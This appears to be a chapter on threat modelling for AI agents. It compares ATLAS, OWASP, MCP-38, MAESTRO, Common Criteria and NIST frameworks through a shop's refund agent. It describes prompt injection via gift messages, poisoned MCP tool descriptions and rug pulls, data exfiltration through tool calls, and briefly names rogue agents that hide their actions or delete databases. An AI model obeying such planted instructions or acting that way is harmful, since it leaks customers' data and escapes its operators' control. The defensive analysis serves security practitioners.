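Each ATLAS entry has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Of the 21 agent entries, 2 are feasible, 13 demonstrated and 6 realized. ATLAS therefore records fewer real attacks on agents than its reputation might suggest, but a team can use the ratings to tell which entries describe them.

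The ratings can also be too low. One of the two entries rated feasible is "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning", in which an attacker plants text in a database that an agent searches, as in the shop's gift-message problem. Researchers found a very similar problem at bunq, and their finding seems to meet MITRE's definition of "Demonstrated".

The team can use ATLAS to write the parcel-tracker attack as a sequence of steps. The supplier publishes a poisoned tool, the tool's description misleads the agent, and the agent sends out the addresses in a tool call. ATLAS has an entry for each step, and the last is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The attack fails if any step is blocked, so the defender can look for the easiest one to block. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre within MITRE, did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by mapping attack patterns to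 ATLAS and identifying the techniques that attackers depended on.

ATLAS also separates three forms of tool poisoning that call for different checks. The malicious part may be in the tool's description, its code or the answers it returns. A poisoned email tool might have a harmless description and send every message correctly while adding the attacker as a hidden recipient. Reading the description would not reveal this, and even a perfectly cautious model would miss it because the model never sees the code. MITRE rates poisoned code as realized, poisoned descriptions as demonstrated and poisoned answers as feasible.

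The shop could then test its agent. A developer could write a harmless tool whose description asks for addresses it doesn't need, connect it to a copy of the agent with invented orders, and see whether the agent supplies the addresses. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes guidance and code that MITRE and its partners are developing for such simulated attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

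ATLAS is slower to include new attacks because it waits for evidence. MITRE added its first group of techniques for agents at the end of September 2025, seven months after OWASP published its guide. It added tool poisoning in March 2026, 16 months after Anthropic introduced MCP. The delays may now be shorter, since Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that MITRE has a faster process for analysing major incidents.

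ATLAS also has no natural place for an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, because it catalogues attackers' techniques. Nor is it a guide to governance. The shop can learn from it how a supplier could poison a tool, but will have to decide for itself who may approve new tools and how often to review them.

### Ranked risks: the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten risks for people who need something shorter than its full guide. Each risk's number begins with ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

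| Entry | What can happen | Incident that OWASP names |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Something the agent reads changes what it is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent does harm with legitimate tools | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended authority | None |
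| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside part is malicious or compromised | An attack through GitHub's MCP tools |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes the agent's later behaviour | The attack on Gemini's memory |
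| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | An error spreads and grows through automated steps | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent hides what it does or acts on goals of its own | Replit's deletion of a database |

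OWASP compiled the list largely through expert agreement. Volunteers wrote a draft, the public commented on it, and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Cisco, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations checked it. OWASP presents the entries as a response to real incidents, but its announcement names an incident for only six of the ten. It also gives no frequencies or losses to explain why tool misuse is second and memory poisoning sixth, so the ranks are better read as expert judgements than as measurements. The order may still be sound, since experts may have good reasons to worry about forged messages between agents before anyone has publicly reported harm from them.

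Incident data would help. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that OWASP used such data, along with deployment trends, to reorder its separate list for language-model applications. But public incidents tend to involve well-known products that security researchers like to examine, and a shop that loses $3,000 to false refund claims probably won't publish a report about it.

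Even a ranking based on perfect data could be wrong for a particular system. Suppose there are 100 agents, of which 20 have a persistent memory. Memory poisoning costs those 20 an average of $10,000 each a year and the other 80 nothing, while tool misuse costs all 100 an average of $3,000 each. Across all 100, memory poisoning costs an average of $2,000 per agent and tool misuse $3,000, so a general list would correctly put tool misuse first. For the agents with a memory, the order should be reversed. The refund agent has a memory, works alone and depends on a human reviewer for large payments, so the shop could reasonably drop ASI07 and move ASI06 and ASI09 up.

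The poisoned description could go under two entries. OWASP's account of ASI04 includes poisoned MCP components, while CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* includes poisoned tool descriptions in ASI02. A team that chose ASI04 would investigate the supplier, ask who approved the tool and control its updates, while a team that chose ASI02 would restrict what the agent can send through the tool. The shop needs to do both. The list is most useful here for raising the problem with a manager who won't read 17 entries, let alone 170, but a developer will need more detail.

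### Protocols: MCP-38

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) provides that detail for systems that use MCP. When an application connects to an MCP server (a program that offers tools), the server sends the name, description and input format of each tool, and the application passes these to the model. The protocol doesn't limit what the descriptions contain. Anyone who can change text that the model reads can therefore change what the agent does without changing its code.

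Shen and colleagues looked for threats by dividing MCP into four areas: the user's approval of actions, the client software, the messages and the server. For each area, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the results with existing catalogues, merged candidates that shared a cause, and removed those for which they found no documented attack or demonstration. They grouped the remaining 38 threats by the type of defence required.

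The parcel tracker falls under MCP-10, tool description poisoning, if the instruction is in the tool's main description, or under MCP-11, full schema poisoning, if the instruction is in the description of the "context" field. A developer who checks only the main descriptions would catch the first kind of poisoning but miss the second. The leak is MCP-24, data exfiltration via tool output. A related entry, MCP-16, covers a "rug pull", in which a supplier waits for customers to approve a tool, then changes it.

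A team can act on these entries almost immediately. It can print everything the server sends to the model, including the descriptions of individual fields, and have someone read it. It can also save a digital fingerprint of the approved text and refuse any other version until someone has reviewed it. Shen and colleagues also recommend removing imperative instructions from descriptions. This is harder than it sounds because a useful description may include instructions such as "call this tool with the tracking number". An attacker can also avoid the imperative by writing, for example, "Results are more accurate when the context field contains recent delivery addresses." It is safer to put a small program between the agent and the tracker and have it pass on only a tracking number.

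Even with 38 entries, the boundaries are not always clear. MCP-12 covers harmful instructions in files and pages that a tool fetches, and MCP-20 covers those in outside data that reaches the agent through tools, so the gift message fits both. But Shen and colleagues put the two entries in different groups, and the defence for MCP-12's group, checking tool descriptions, would not stop a gift message. The evidence for some entries is also hard to trace. For MCP-22 and MCP-23, two threats to human approval, the table of definitions cites only OWASP's Top 10 and names no attack.

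Catalogues of MCP threats also differ in how they group them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) lists almost forty threats in twelve categories and distinguishes old threats that MCP makes worse from new ones. That would help a company with an established security team see where its existing measures need strengthening and where it has none. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) separates attacks from hazards that need no attacker, such as an agent hallucinating a tracking number.

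A protocol catalogue is limited to threats that involve its protocol. None of the 38 entries is named for an agent's long-term memory, one of the refund agent's main weaknesses. If the shop had copied the tracker's description into its own code instead of connecting through MCP, the model would have received the same instruction, but a developer might have thought that a list of MCP threats didn't apply.

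### Cross-reference tables

The shop may need to use several catalogues at once. Its developers might work from MCP-38 while a large customer asks about the OWASP Top 10 and a security contractor reports its findings in ATLAS terms. A cross-reference table lists the nearest equivalents side by side. For the parcel tracker, it could look like this:

| Part of the attack | MCP-38 | ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 | MAESTRO |
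|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main description contains an instruction | MCP-10 | Tool poisoning: definition and instructions | ASI04 or ASI02 | Supply chain attack |
| A field's description contains the instruction | MCP-11 | Tool poisoning: definition and instructions | ASI04 or ASI02 | Supply chain attack |
| The supplier adds the instruction after approval | MCP-16 | AI supply chain rug pull | ASI04, among others | Supply chain attack |
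| The agent sends out the addresses | MCP-24 | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | ASI02 | Data leakage |

The table is more reliable when read from left to right than from right to left. The shop might start checking fingerprints, which stops a supplier from changing an approved tool, and mark ASI04 as dealt with. Someone reading back from ASI04 to MCP-38 would then conclude that MCP-10 and MCP-11 are also covered, but a tool description that was poisoned from the beginning still has a valid fingerprint. Any table that reduces 38 entries to ten will lead to errors like this if people use it to count what they have covered.

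A poor match can also lead readers to the wrong defence. Shen and colleagues observe that the nearest ATT&CK technique to tool description poisoning is supply chain compromise, although the mechanism is entirely different. A common defence against supply chain tampering is a digital signature, which proves who produced the software and that nobody has altered it since. If the supplier wrote the malicious description, the signature will still be genuine. MITRE links many ATLAS techniques to their ATT&CK equivalents but gives none for tool poisoning, so readers at least know to look elsewhere for a defence.

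Some mismatches arise because one catalogue classifies threats by how they work and another by the damage they do. Shen and colleagues assign indirect prompt injection to a single STRIDE category, information disclosure. That suits the many injections that steal data. The kettle email fits elevation of privilege better, but a team that looked up that category in the table would not find indirect injection.

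Catalogues can classify an incident differently even when they all cite it. According to Shen and colleagues, attackers put malicious files in public projects on GitHub in early 2025. When a developer's assistant read one through an MCP tool, the file contained instructions to use another tool to take data from the developer's private projects. OWASP's example for ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities, appears to be the same incident. But the first tool worked as intended and the malicious instructions were in the file it fetched, so the incident wouldn't count as tool poisoning under ATLAS's definitions, and vetting the tool's supplier would not have helped.

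ATLAS also gives the same ATT&CK number, T1211, for exploiting software to steal credentials and for exploiting it to evade defences, so one of the two links is probably a mistake.

A table loses less information if it records the type of match. While building MCP-38, Shen and colleagues labelled each candidate threat as covered by an existing catalogue, partly covered or new. The shop can also write the threat in its own words, such as "the tracking supplier receives the addresses of people whose parcels it isn't carrying", and attach the catalogue numbers as labels. The developers can then test whether this still happens, whichever number the customer or the contractor prefers.

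## Selecting and rewriting entries for one system

Specialising a template means turning it into the threat model of one system. A team drops the entries that can't apply, rewrites the rest with the names of its own components, adds threats that the template lacks, and records the assumption behind each decision. For example, the shop might drop an entry about messages between agents because it has only one agent. It would write "no other agent sends text to this one" next to the dropped entry, so that somebody can check later whether that is still true. Some older security standards have formal rules for such changes, but the agent catalogues leave most of the changes to the team's judgement.

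The refund agent has changed since the first sketch. After reading about memory poisoning, the shop moved its refund policy into a file that only staff can edit and stopped keeping case notes, so the agent now handles each email with no memory of earlier ones. It still works alone, reaches the parcel tracker through an MCP server and needs staff approval for refunds above $200.

### OWASP's six questions

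OWASP arranges its detailed threat descriptions under six yes-or-no questions about the system. A builder includes a group of entries in the threat model only if the answer to its question is yes. The shop would answer as follows.

| Question | Entries it brings in | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned behaviour, T8 untraceability | Yes: the model chooses the next tool call |
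| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucination | No |
| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 code attacks, T16 protocol abuse, T17 supply chain compromise | Yes: it has five tools |
| 4. Does the system rely on authentication? | T9 impersonation | Yes: the agent logs in to the payment provider |
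| 5. Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelmed reviewers, T15 human manipulation | Yes: staff approve large refunds |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 communication poisoning, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

The shop keeps 12 of the 17 entries, which leaves 45 of the 66 attack scenarios to read. Despite its misleading title, T16 falls under the question about tools, and the shop keeps it because the parcel tracker is a tool.

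### Checking what the questions keep and drop

T11, on code attacks, stays in the shop's list even though the agent neither writes nor runs code, because Question 3 doesn't distinguish between a tool that sends email and one that runs commands on a server. The shop can remove T11 by hand, but a developer should first check the order search tool. If the tool accepts only an order number, the shop can remove the entry. If it builds a database command from whatever text the model supplies, an attacker may be able to insert their own command, and the entry should stay.

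Removing an entry that applies is a more expensive mistake than keeping one that doesn't. Question 2 wrongly removes T5, cascading hallucination, because the agent has no stored memory. OWASP's description of T5 lists reflection, self-critique and memory recall as ways a single agent can reinforce a false fact, and only memory recall could require a store that outlasts the task. The model could still invent a rule that damaged kitchenware entitles the customer to a refund of the whole order, and then pay out $180 for a $40 kettle. No member of staff would see the refund because it is below $200.

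Agentic Threat Modeling, a project that publishes a free playbook for the seven-layer method MAESTRO, gives a similar example. Its case studies come from OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) and include an agent that processes staff expenses. The project's *Case Studies* says the most dangerous pattern for that system is one in which the model makes up a rule, a document search finds a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim. The refund agent could misread its policy file in the same way. The shop would have kept T5 under MAESTRO, because the project's *Quick Reference* assigns that entry to the model and the agent framework, and every agent has both. The shop should restore T5 as "the agent pays under a rule that the shop does not have". As a control, the agent could name the policy clause it is applying, and ordinary code could check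 that the clause exists and allows the amount.

Leaving out T1 also needs a little more justification. OWASP's entry includes short-term memory, which is what the agent holds while it works on a single task, and mentions attacks that make an agent repeat a sensitive operation. A very long email might push the record of a payment out of the text the model can still see, after which the model pays again. The shop can leave T1 out as long as its refund tool prevents this by blocking a second payment for the same item.

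Two of the questions can lead a developer to drop threats that still apply. If a shop's customers write in without logging on, its developer could reasonably answer "no" to question 4, which would remove impersonation from the threat model even though impersonation is easy in that system. T8, on missing records, depends on question 1, so a shop whose system follows a fixed sequence of steps would drop it. But that shop also pays out money and will need to know who received a refund and why.

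Specialists disagree about whether T14 applies to a single agent. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* drops T12 for a lone agent but keeps T14 because people can send hostile requests to a single agent too. T2 and T6 already cover those requests, though, and T14 mostly concerns how agents delegate to one another, so the shop loses little by leaving it out.

Keeping an irrelevant entry takes a few minutes of work, but a team that drops a relevant one may never think about that threat again. So it makes sense to accept each "yes" without much argument and, for each "no", to read the short description of every entry that would be removed. For the shop, that means reading five paragraphs.

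### OWASP's three worked examples

OWASP's guide contains three example threat models, although its introduction refers to four: an office co-pilot with access to an employee's email, files and calendar (11 entries), an agent that watches smart-home security cameras (10 entries), and an agent that handles expense claims (9 entries).

Six entries appear in all three examples: memory poisoning (T1), tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), goal manipulation (T6), misaligned behaviour (T7) and untraceability (T8). T14 appears in none. Three examples from the same group of volunteers are weak evidence that every agent needs these six. T1 appears in all three because OWASP gave each product a memory that an attacker could corrupt. The refund agent, for example, has no such memory.

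The examples don't follow from the six questions either. The expense agent's nine entries come from five of the six groups, all except authentication, but answering "yes" to those five questions would bring in 16 entries. The missing entries include supply chain compromise (T17), though an expense agent is as likely as any other agent to use a third-party model and libraries. OWASP doesn't explain the omissions.

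The original list had 15 threats, according to Agentic Threat Modeling's *Changelog* (2026), so T16 and T17 arrived with version 1.1, which OWASP called a minor update. Both appear only in the co-pilot example, probably because OWASP revised that example and left the other two alone. A reader who finds T17 missing from the expense model can't tell whether somebody considered and rejected it or nobody went back to check, which is the reason to write down why an entry is absent.

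The examples are more useful as demonstrations of rewriting. Here is how tool misuse (T2) turns out in each.

| System | How the attacker gets in | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office co-pilot | Hidden instructions in something the co-pilot reads | Searches the user's data, then creates a calendar invitation | The attacker receives sensitive information in the invitation |
| Smart-home cameras | Not stated | Clears the log of intrusions | The attacker stays undetected |
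| Expense claims | An invoice that is malformed but still valid | Exports customer records and emails them | The records reach an address the attacker controls |

Most people reading the catalogue's general wording, about manipulating an agent into abusing its tools, would not have thought of a calendar as a way to send out stolen data. The expense version is just as specific about the attack's route. OWASP doesn't specify how somebody "tricks" the agent in the camera version, so a team could not test for the attack or decide where to block it. In another camera example, the agent unlocks doors at night, although the product description mentions only cameras. A team that listed its components first would see whether the lock didn't belong in the example or was missing from the description.

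For the refund agent, T2 could become:

> A customer places a $15 order and writes in the gift message that the account is due refunds on all earlier orders. The customer then emails about a late parcel. The agent looks up the order, reads the message and refunds nine earlier orders, each worth less than $200, to the customer's own card.

Rewriting the entry in this much detail exposes a fault in the controls, because all nine refunds satisfy the limits that the shop had planned to enforce outside the model. The shop also needs a rule that an email can lead to a refund on only one order, the one the customer wrote about. The catalogue entry's advice to "set clear operational boundaries" fits the rules equally well with or without this addition.

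### Adding threats that the template lacks

Suppose a customer buys six pans for $90 each, a total of $540. If the customer claims in one email that all six arrived dented, the refund goes to a member of staff. If the customer instead sends six emails over two weeks, each claiming that one pan arrived dented, the agent pays $90 six times and no one reviews the refunds. None of the 17 entries is about this fraud. The closest entry the shop kept is tool misuse, which advises limiting how often the agent uses a tool, but that would help only if the shop counted refunds per order over several weeks. OWASP has a scenario in which fragmented approvals get a fraudulent payment past manual checks, but the attacker in it uses a rogue agent to spread the payment across several other agents. That scenario belongs to T13, which the shop dropped at question 6.

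The gap is understandable because the fraud exploits the $200 rule and would also work on a human clerk, though a clerk might recognise the name by the third email. The refund agent has no memory of earlier cases, so the change that protected the shop from memory poisoning made this fraud easier. The refund tool could add up all refunds on an order and ask for approval once the total passes $200. The third pan would bring the total to $270 and require approval, so the shop would lose at most $180.

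A team can find threats like this by tracing a business process from start to finish. Salesforce's *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks*, a training unit for people who set up agents, has readers write out a process and mark each point where the agent deals with people, data or other systems. At each point, they ask what could go wrong, what would happen if the agent acted too early or too late, and who could exploit the step. They then decide whether to fix, monitor or accept each risk.

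In Salesforce's sample process for customer support, the agent receives a request, reviews the data and responds to the customer. A person gives approval only after that, and then the system is updated. If the shop copied that order, a customer claiming $450 could receive an email promising the money before any staff had seen the claim, and the shop would then have to pay or break its word. Builders would find this problem at once by asking whether the agent could act too early, but would miss it if they looked only for hostile behaviour, because no attacker is involved.

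Salesforce also gives the example of a quarterly report that never reaches the regulator, although the agent reports that it completed every step. At the shop, a request for approval could fail to reach the staff while the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The remedy is a simple alert for any refund that has waited more than a day.

Agentic Threat Modeling leaves threats about inconsistent data shared between agents out of single-agent models, but warns that some still apply if the agent handles many requests at the same time. For example, two emails about the kettle might arrive within a second of each other. The shop's software starts two runs of the agent, both find that nobody has refunded the order, and both refund it. The answer to question 6 is still "no", so the builder has to add this threat by hand.

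### MAESTRO's process and forms

A team using the six questions reaches the catalogue almost immediately. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has ten phases, and the team first uses the catalogue in the sixth. Before that, the team describes the business, maps the architecture, and studies the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data. Afterwards, it plans controls, checks the code for them, assesses the remaining risk and writes up the results.

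The preparation can reveal things that a catalogue won't. To map trust boundaries, the team has to list every place where the system accepts data without verifying it. At the shop, that list should include the gift message. The project's guide for single agents gives a clearer hint, as its sample scope for a finance agent includes prompt injection through "backend data fields".

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates* supplies a form for each stage. The business context form has eight fields, including data sensitivity, applicable regulations, kinds of user and the agent's degree of autonomy. Most are easy to complete for the refund agent. Autonomy is harder because the form offers only three choices: a person approves every action, the agent acts but a person can intervene, or the agent acts without oversight. No single choice fits the refund agent, which can pay $199 on its own but needs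 permission to pay $201. The shop should enter both arrangements and the amount above which the agent needs permission, since several of its threats depend on that amount.

On the layer-mapping form, the builder lists every component at each of MAESTRO's seven layers. The shop's rented model goes in layer 1, and the order database and policy file go in layer 2. The tool definitions belong in layer 3, the server in layer 4, the logs and approval queue in layer 5, and the code that enforces refund limits in layer 6. Layer 7 holds the customers, the payment provider and the tracking supplier. A component can appear in more than one layer, as an MCP server does when its tool definitions go in layer 3 and the machine it runs on goes in layer 4. Listing the parcel tracker in both layers is useful because different people may read the tool descriptions and look after the servers.

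Each threat then gets a card with 15 fields, including the affected components, what an attacker needs beforehand, the impact, the controls, and ratings that help with ranking later. One field holds the matching OWASP number, which can be ambiguous because the playbook follows the original 15 threats and then adds its own numbers. Its T16 is a model that treats identical claims differently, and its T17 is an agent that applies an outdated policy. In OWASP's current version, T16 is protocol abuse and T17 is supply chain compromise. The shop should therefore write the catalogue's name and version next to every number.

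Agentic Threat Modeling's *Quickstart* describes a 30-minute "minimum viable threat model" for teams with little time. The team spends five minutes each on the business context, the layer mapping and the trust boundaries, ten on choosing threats and five on controls. It chooses from a checklist of 27 threats, including prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions, which MAESTRO's original layer lists lacked. The team should finish with 10 to 15 threats, and with one control to prevent and one to detect each serious threat.

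Ten minutes for 27 threats leaves about 22 seconds each, which is enough to recognise a familiar problem but not to discover that strangers write some of the data in the order database. The project states that the result is incomplete. Its time estimates also conflict, because the *Quick Reference* gives two to four hours for the lightweight analysis.

The *Quick Reference* has a decision tree for choosing how much analysis to do. A system that is business-critical or handles confidential data needs the full analysis of two to five days. If neither applies but the system is open to the public, it needs a standard analysis of one to two days. The refund agent reads customers' home addresses, so if the shop classes those as confidential, the agent needs the full analysis. That is a lot of time for two developers to give one agent, though it is easier to justify if the agent can spend the shop's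 money all day. A sensible compromise would be to do the 30-minute version before building anything, when it is still easy to remove a tool, and the longer analysis before real customers can write in.

### The assumption log

The threat cards have no field for assumptions, and a dropped entry has no card because teams fill in cards only for the threats they identify. This is a weakness when specialising a catalogue, since only the assumption form links threats to assumptions. On that form, the team records the assumption, the reason for it, what happens if it is wrong, how to check it, and whether anyone has checked it. Agentic Threat Modeling calls "impact if wrong" the most important field because it lists the threats that would become relevant or change in severity.

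An assumption has to be specific enough that it could turn out false. The project's example of a bad assumption is "The system is mostly secure", and its example of a good one is that every MCP tool call authenticates with a short-lived token. The shop's log might begin like this.

| Assumption | Decisions that depend on it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps nothing between emails | T1 dropped | Send two emails and ask in the second about the first |
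| No other agent sends text to this one | T12, T13 and T14 dropped | Ask each supplier whether a language model writes its tool's answers |
| No tool runs code or commands that the model writes | T11 dropped | Read the code behind each tool, starting with the order search |
| Mail from a customer's address comes from that customer | Controls for T2 and T9 | Send a message with a forged sender |
| The refund tool pays only once for each item | T1 dropped; control for simultaneous emails | Request the same refund twice in the same second |

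Now suppose that customers complain about having to repeat themselves, and a developer lets the agent save a summary of each conversation. The first assumption is now false. The shop had dropped memory poisoning (T1) only because the agent had no memory, so the team has to consider it again. It may also need to revise T5, since an invented rule could get into a summary and affect later refunds. Without the log, the threat model would still contain no mention of memory, and a new colleague could easily assume that somebody had examined the risk and found it harmless.

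The team may also need to reopen entries it kept. If the forged message gets through, the rule that limits refunds to the sender's own orders no longer restricts an impostor. The money would still go to the real customer's card, but the agent might send order details to a reply address the impostor chose. T9 was already in the threat model, but the shop's reason for thinking it had dealt with T9 no longer holds. The log should therefore list the controls that depend on an assumption as well as the dropped entries.

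Changes to the system sometimes help. Saved summaries might let the agent detect that the customer with the dented pans has written five times before. If the shop stopped using the parcel tracker, and with it the MCP server, it could drop T16.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe thorough initial assessments that went out of date as developers added tools, edited the agent's standing instructions or switched on a new form of memory. They build a scanner that looks for such changes in code, so they have a stake in the problem, but these changes are routine. Agentic Threat Modeling recommends keeping the threat model in the same version-control system as the code and restarting the analysis at a point that depends on what changed. A new component sends the team back to the architecture phase, and a new regulation sends it back to the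 analysis of attackers. A change to a control's code requires only another check of that code.

A business decision can invalidate an assumption without changing the software's design. OWASP SAMM, a model organisations use to assess their own security practices, treats a change in business context as a reason to review the threat model. If the shop raised its approval threshold from $200 to $500 before Christmas to save its staff work, the diagram would stay the same. But a thief could then claim refunds for five of the six pans in a single email, and the control that adds up refunds on an order would allow $450 instead of $180.

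The second assumption in the table would also fail if the tracking supplier began using a language model to write the tracker's answers, which it could do without telling anyone. The shop can't inspect the supplier's system, and an emailed assurance is weak evidence. Agentic Threat Modeling advises teams to treat an unchecked assumption as a risk if a lot depends on it. The shop could stop relying on this one by having the small program that limits what the agent sends to the tracker also filter the answers, so that the agent receives only a date and one of a few fixed phrases, such as "out for delivery". Who or what wrote the answer would then matter much less.

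## Formal rules for tailoring: protection profiles and control overlays

The shop dropped memory poisoning from its threat model by writing one line in a log, and nobody else had to agree. Older security standards have stricter procedures for turning a general document into a specific one. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, limits what a product's maker can change in a general specification. The US standards agency NIST has a looser system for adapting its catalogue of controls, and is now applying it to AI, including agents.

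### Protection profiles and security targets

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) distinguishes a protection profile, which covers a class of product such as firewalls, from a security target, which covers one product, such as version 18.5 of a particular firewall. The profile is a template for the target. Governments and large companies write profiles to set out what they want to buy, and groups of developers or users write them to agree on a minimum standard. A product's maker usually sponsors its security target.

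Both documents start with the threats, the policies of the organisation that will use the product, and assumptions about the product's environment. The author derives objectives for the product and others for its environment from these, then turns the product's objectives into requirements that an evaluator can check. The requirements come from a shared stock of numbered components, many with blanks. An author can adapt a component through four operations.

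Suppose a group of retailers wrote a profile for agents that pay refunds. The operations could work like this:

| Operation | What the author does | Example from the standard | Example for refund agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Fills in a blank | Detect when 3 attempts to log in have failed | Ask for approval when refunds on one order pass $200 |
| Selection | Chooses from a list | Run self-tests at start-up, periodically or on request | Refuse a payment above the limit, or send it to a member of staff |
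| Iteration | Uses one component several times with different details | One cryptography requirement for signatures and another for encrypting data | One hourly limit for the refund tool and another for the reply tool |
| Refinement | Makes the wording stricter | Users must log in, specifically with a username and password | The approver must be someone who has not handled the claim before |

The newest edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), and ISO/IEC (2025) kept all four operations in the final draft.

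The profile's author can leave a blank open or narrow the range of answers, but the target's author must fill every remaining blank. The retailers might accept any approval limit up to $500, and the shop would enter $200.

A selection can add further requirements. In one of the standard's examples, a maker who chooses IPsec from four ways of securing a connection must also include the requirements for IPsec. The retailers could similarly require a maker who chooses "send it to a member of staff" to show the customer's original email on the approval screen. OWASP's six yes-or-no questions add entries in much the same way, but a team can ignore the result, while a maker who wants a certificate must include the added requirements.

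A refinement is allowed only if any product that meets the refined requirement also meets the original. The shop therefore couldn't restrict the approval rule to new customers, because an agent that paid regular customers without approval would meet the refined rule but fail the original. If the shop needed a requirement that no existing component expressed, it could define an "extended component", as long as an evaluator could establish whether a product met it. OWASP's advice to "set clear operational boundaries" would have to be made much more specific before an evaluator could do that.

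### What a maker can add and cannot remove

Each profile states how closely a target has to follow it.

| Kind of conformance | What the security target contains |
|---|---|
| Exact | The profile's threats, objectives and requirements with the blanks filled in, and no additions except those the profile lists as optional |
| Strict | Everything in the profile, plus any threats, objectives and requirements that the maker adds |
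| Demonstrable | Different wording if the maker prefers, with an explanation of why it is at least as demanding |

Despite its name, strict conformance gives the maker more freedom than exact conformance. For both strict and demonstrable conformance, the standard has a general condition that is easy to write in symbols. Let *T*(*X*) be the set of products that meet a document *X*, and *E*(*X*) the set of operating environments that meet its conditions. A target *S* conforms to a profile *P* only if

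*T*(*S*) ⊆ *T*(*P*) and *E*(*P*) ⊆ *E*(*S*).

Any product that satisfies the target must also satisfy the profile, and any environment that is adequate for the profile must also be adequate for the target. The maker can therefore require more of the product and less of its environment than the profile does, but not the reverse.

Suppose the retailers' profile requires strict conformance and lists impersonation as a threat that the agent itself must counter. The shop then can't add the assumption from its log that mail from a customer's address comes from that customer, because that would excuse the agent from countering impersonation. It can add a threat, such as a customer who claims for six dented pans one at a time. If the profile assumes that the mail service rejects forged senders, the shop can delete that assumption by making its agent check senders itself.

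However, the shop could not delete memory poisoning if the profile included it, even though its agent has no memory, because a strictly conforming target must keep every threat in the profile. Common Criteria handles features that only some products have, such as Bluetooth, by putting them in modules that extend a base profile. The retailers could write a memory module, and the shop would leave it out. The profile's authors then decide which threats are relevant, instead of the builder, so they have to foresee which features will vary. If they assumed that every refund agent has a memory, the shop might have to give up on conformance, because the standard doesn't allow partial conformance. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board makes profile authors responsible for setting requirements that makers can meet.

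When one component depends on another, authors also have to include both or explain in writing why one is missing. The explanation should show that the missing component is unnecessary, or that the product's environment or other requirements do its job. For example, a limit on refunds per customer depends on knowing who the customer is. If the shop left out a requirement to identify customers, it would have to name whatever else identifies them.

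### NIST's baselines and overlays

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls against attacks, human error, natural disasters and structural failures. Few systems need every control, so a companion volume, SP 800-53B, provides ready-made selections, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high harm. An organisation picks a baseline and then tailors it.

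*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) lists several parts of tailoring. The organisation considers where each control applies, sets parameters such as how often to run a scan, and adds details for the people who will implement the control. It can also replace a control it can't implement with a compensating one. For example, a company with only two developers may be unable to have an independent colleague approve every code change, so it might pay a contractor to review the changes each month.

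An overlay is a control baseline tailored in advance for a technology, an industry or a type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline. Any interested group can write one. An overlay can add, modify or eliminate controls, so it may require less than its baseline, whereas a Common Criteria target can't require less than its profile.

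For the AI overlays, Pillitteri and Vassilev propose that an organisation describe its use of AI, assess the risks, choose and tailor controls, and compare them with the controls it already has. Their example is an attacker who corrupts a model to create hidden flaws. They list 11 controls that might help, including least privilege, software integrity checks and supply-chain controls, and ask which of these the organisation has and whether they cover the AI system. This comparison matters because a company can have a control that doesn't cover its agent. The shop, for example, may have excellent virus protection on its office computers but nothing that examines the parcel tracker's tool description.

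### The overlays for agents

NIST began its AI overlay project, COSAiS, in 2025. The project's main page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. The term "super intelligence" in the title follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, which told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The project is now called COSIS, but older documents keep the original name, so a team looking for the overlays may need to search for both.

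NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as able to decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. In the multi-agent case, agents also coordinate with one another. The refund agent fits the single-agent case, as does an office copilot that creates calendar entries, an example ExecutiveGov takes from the concept paper.

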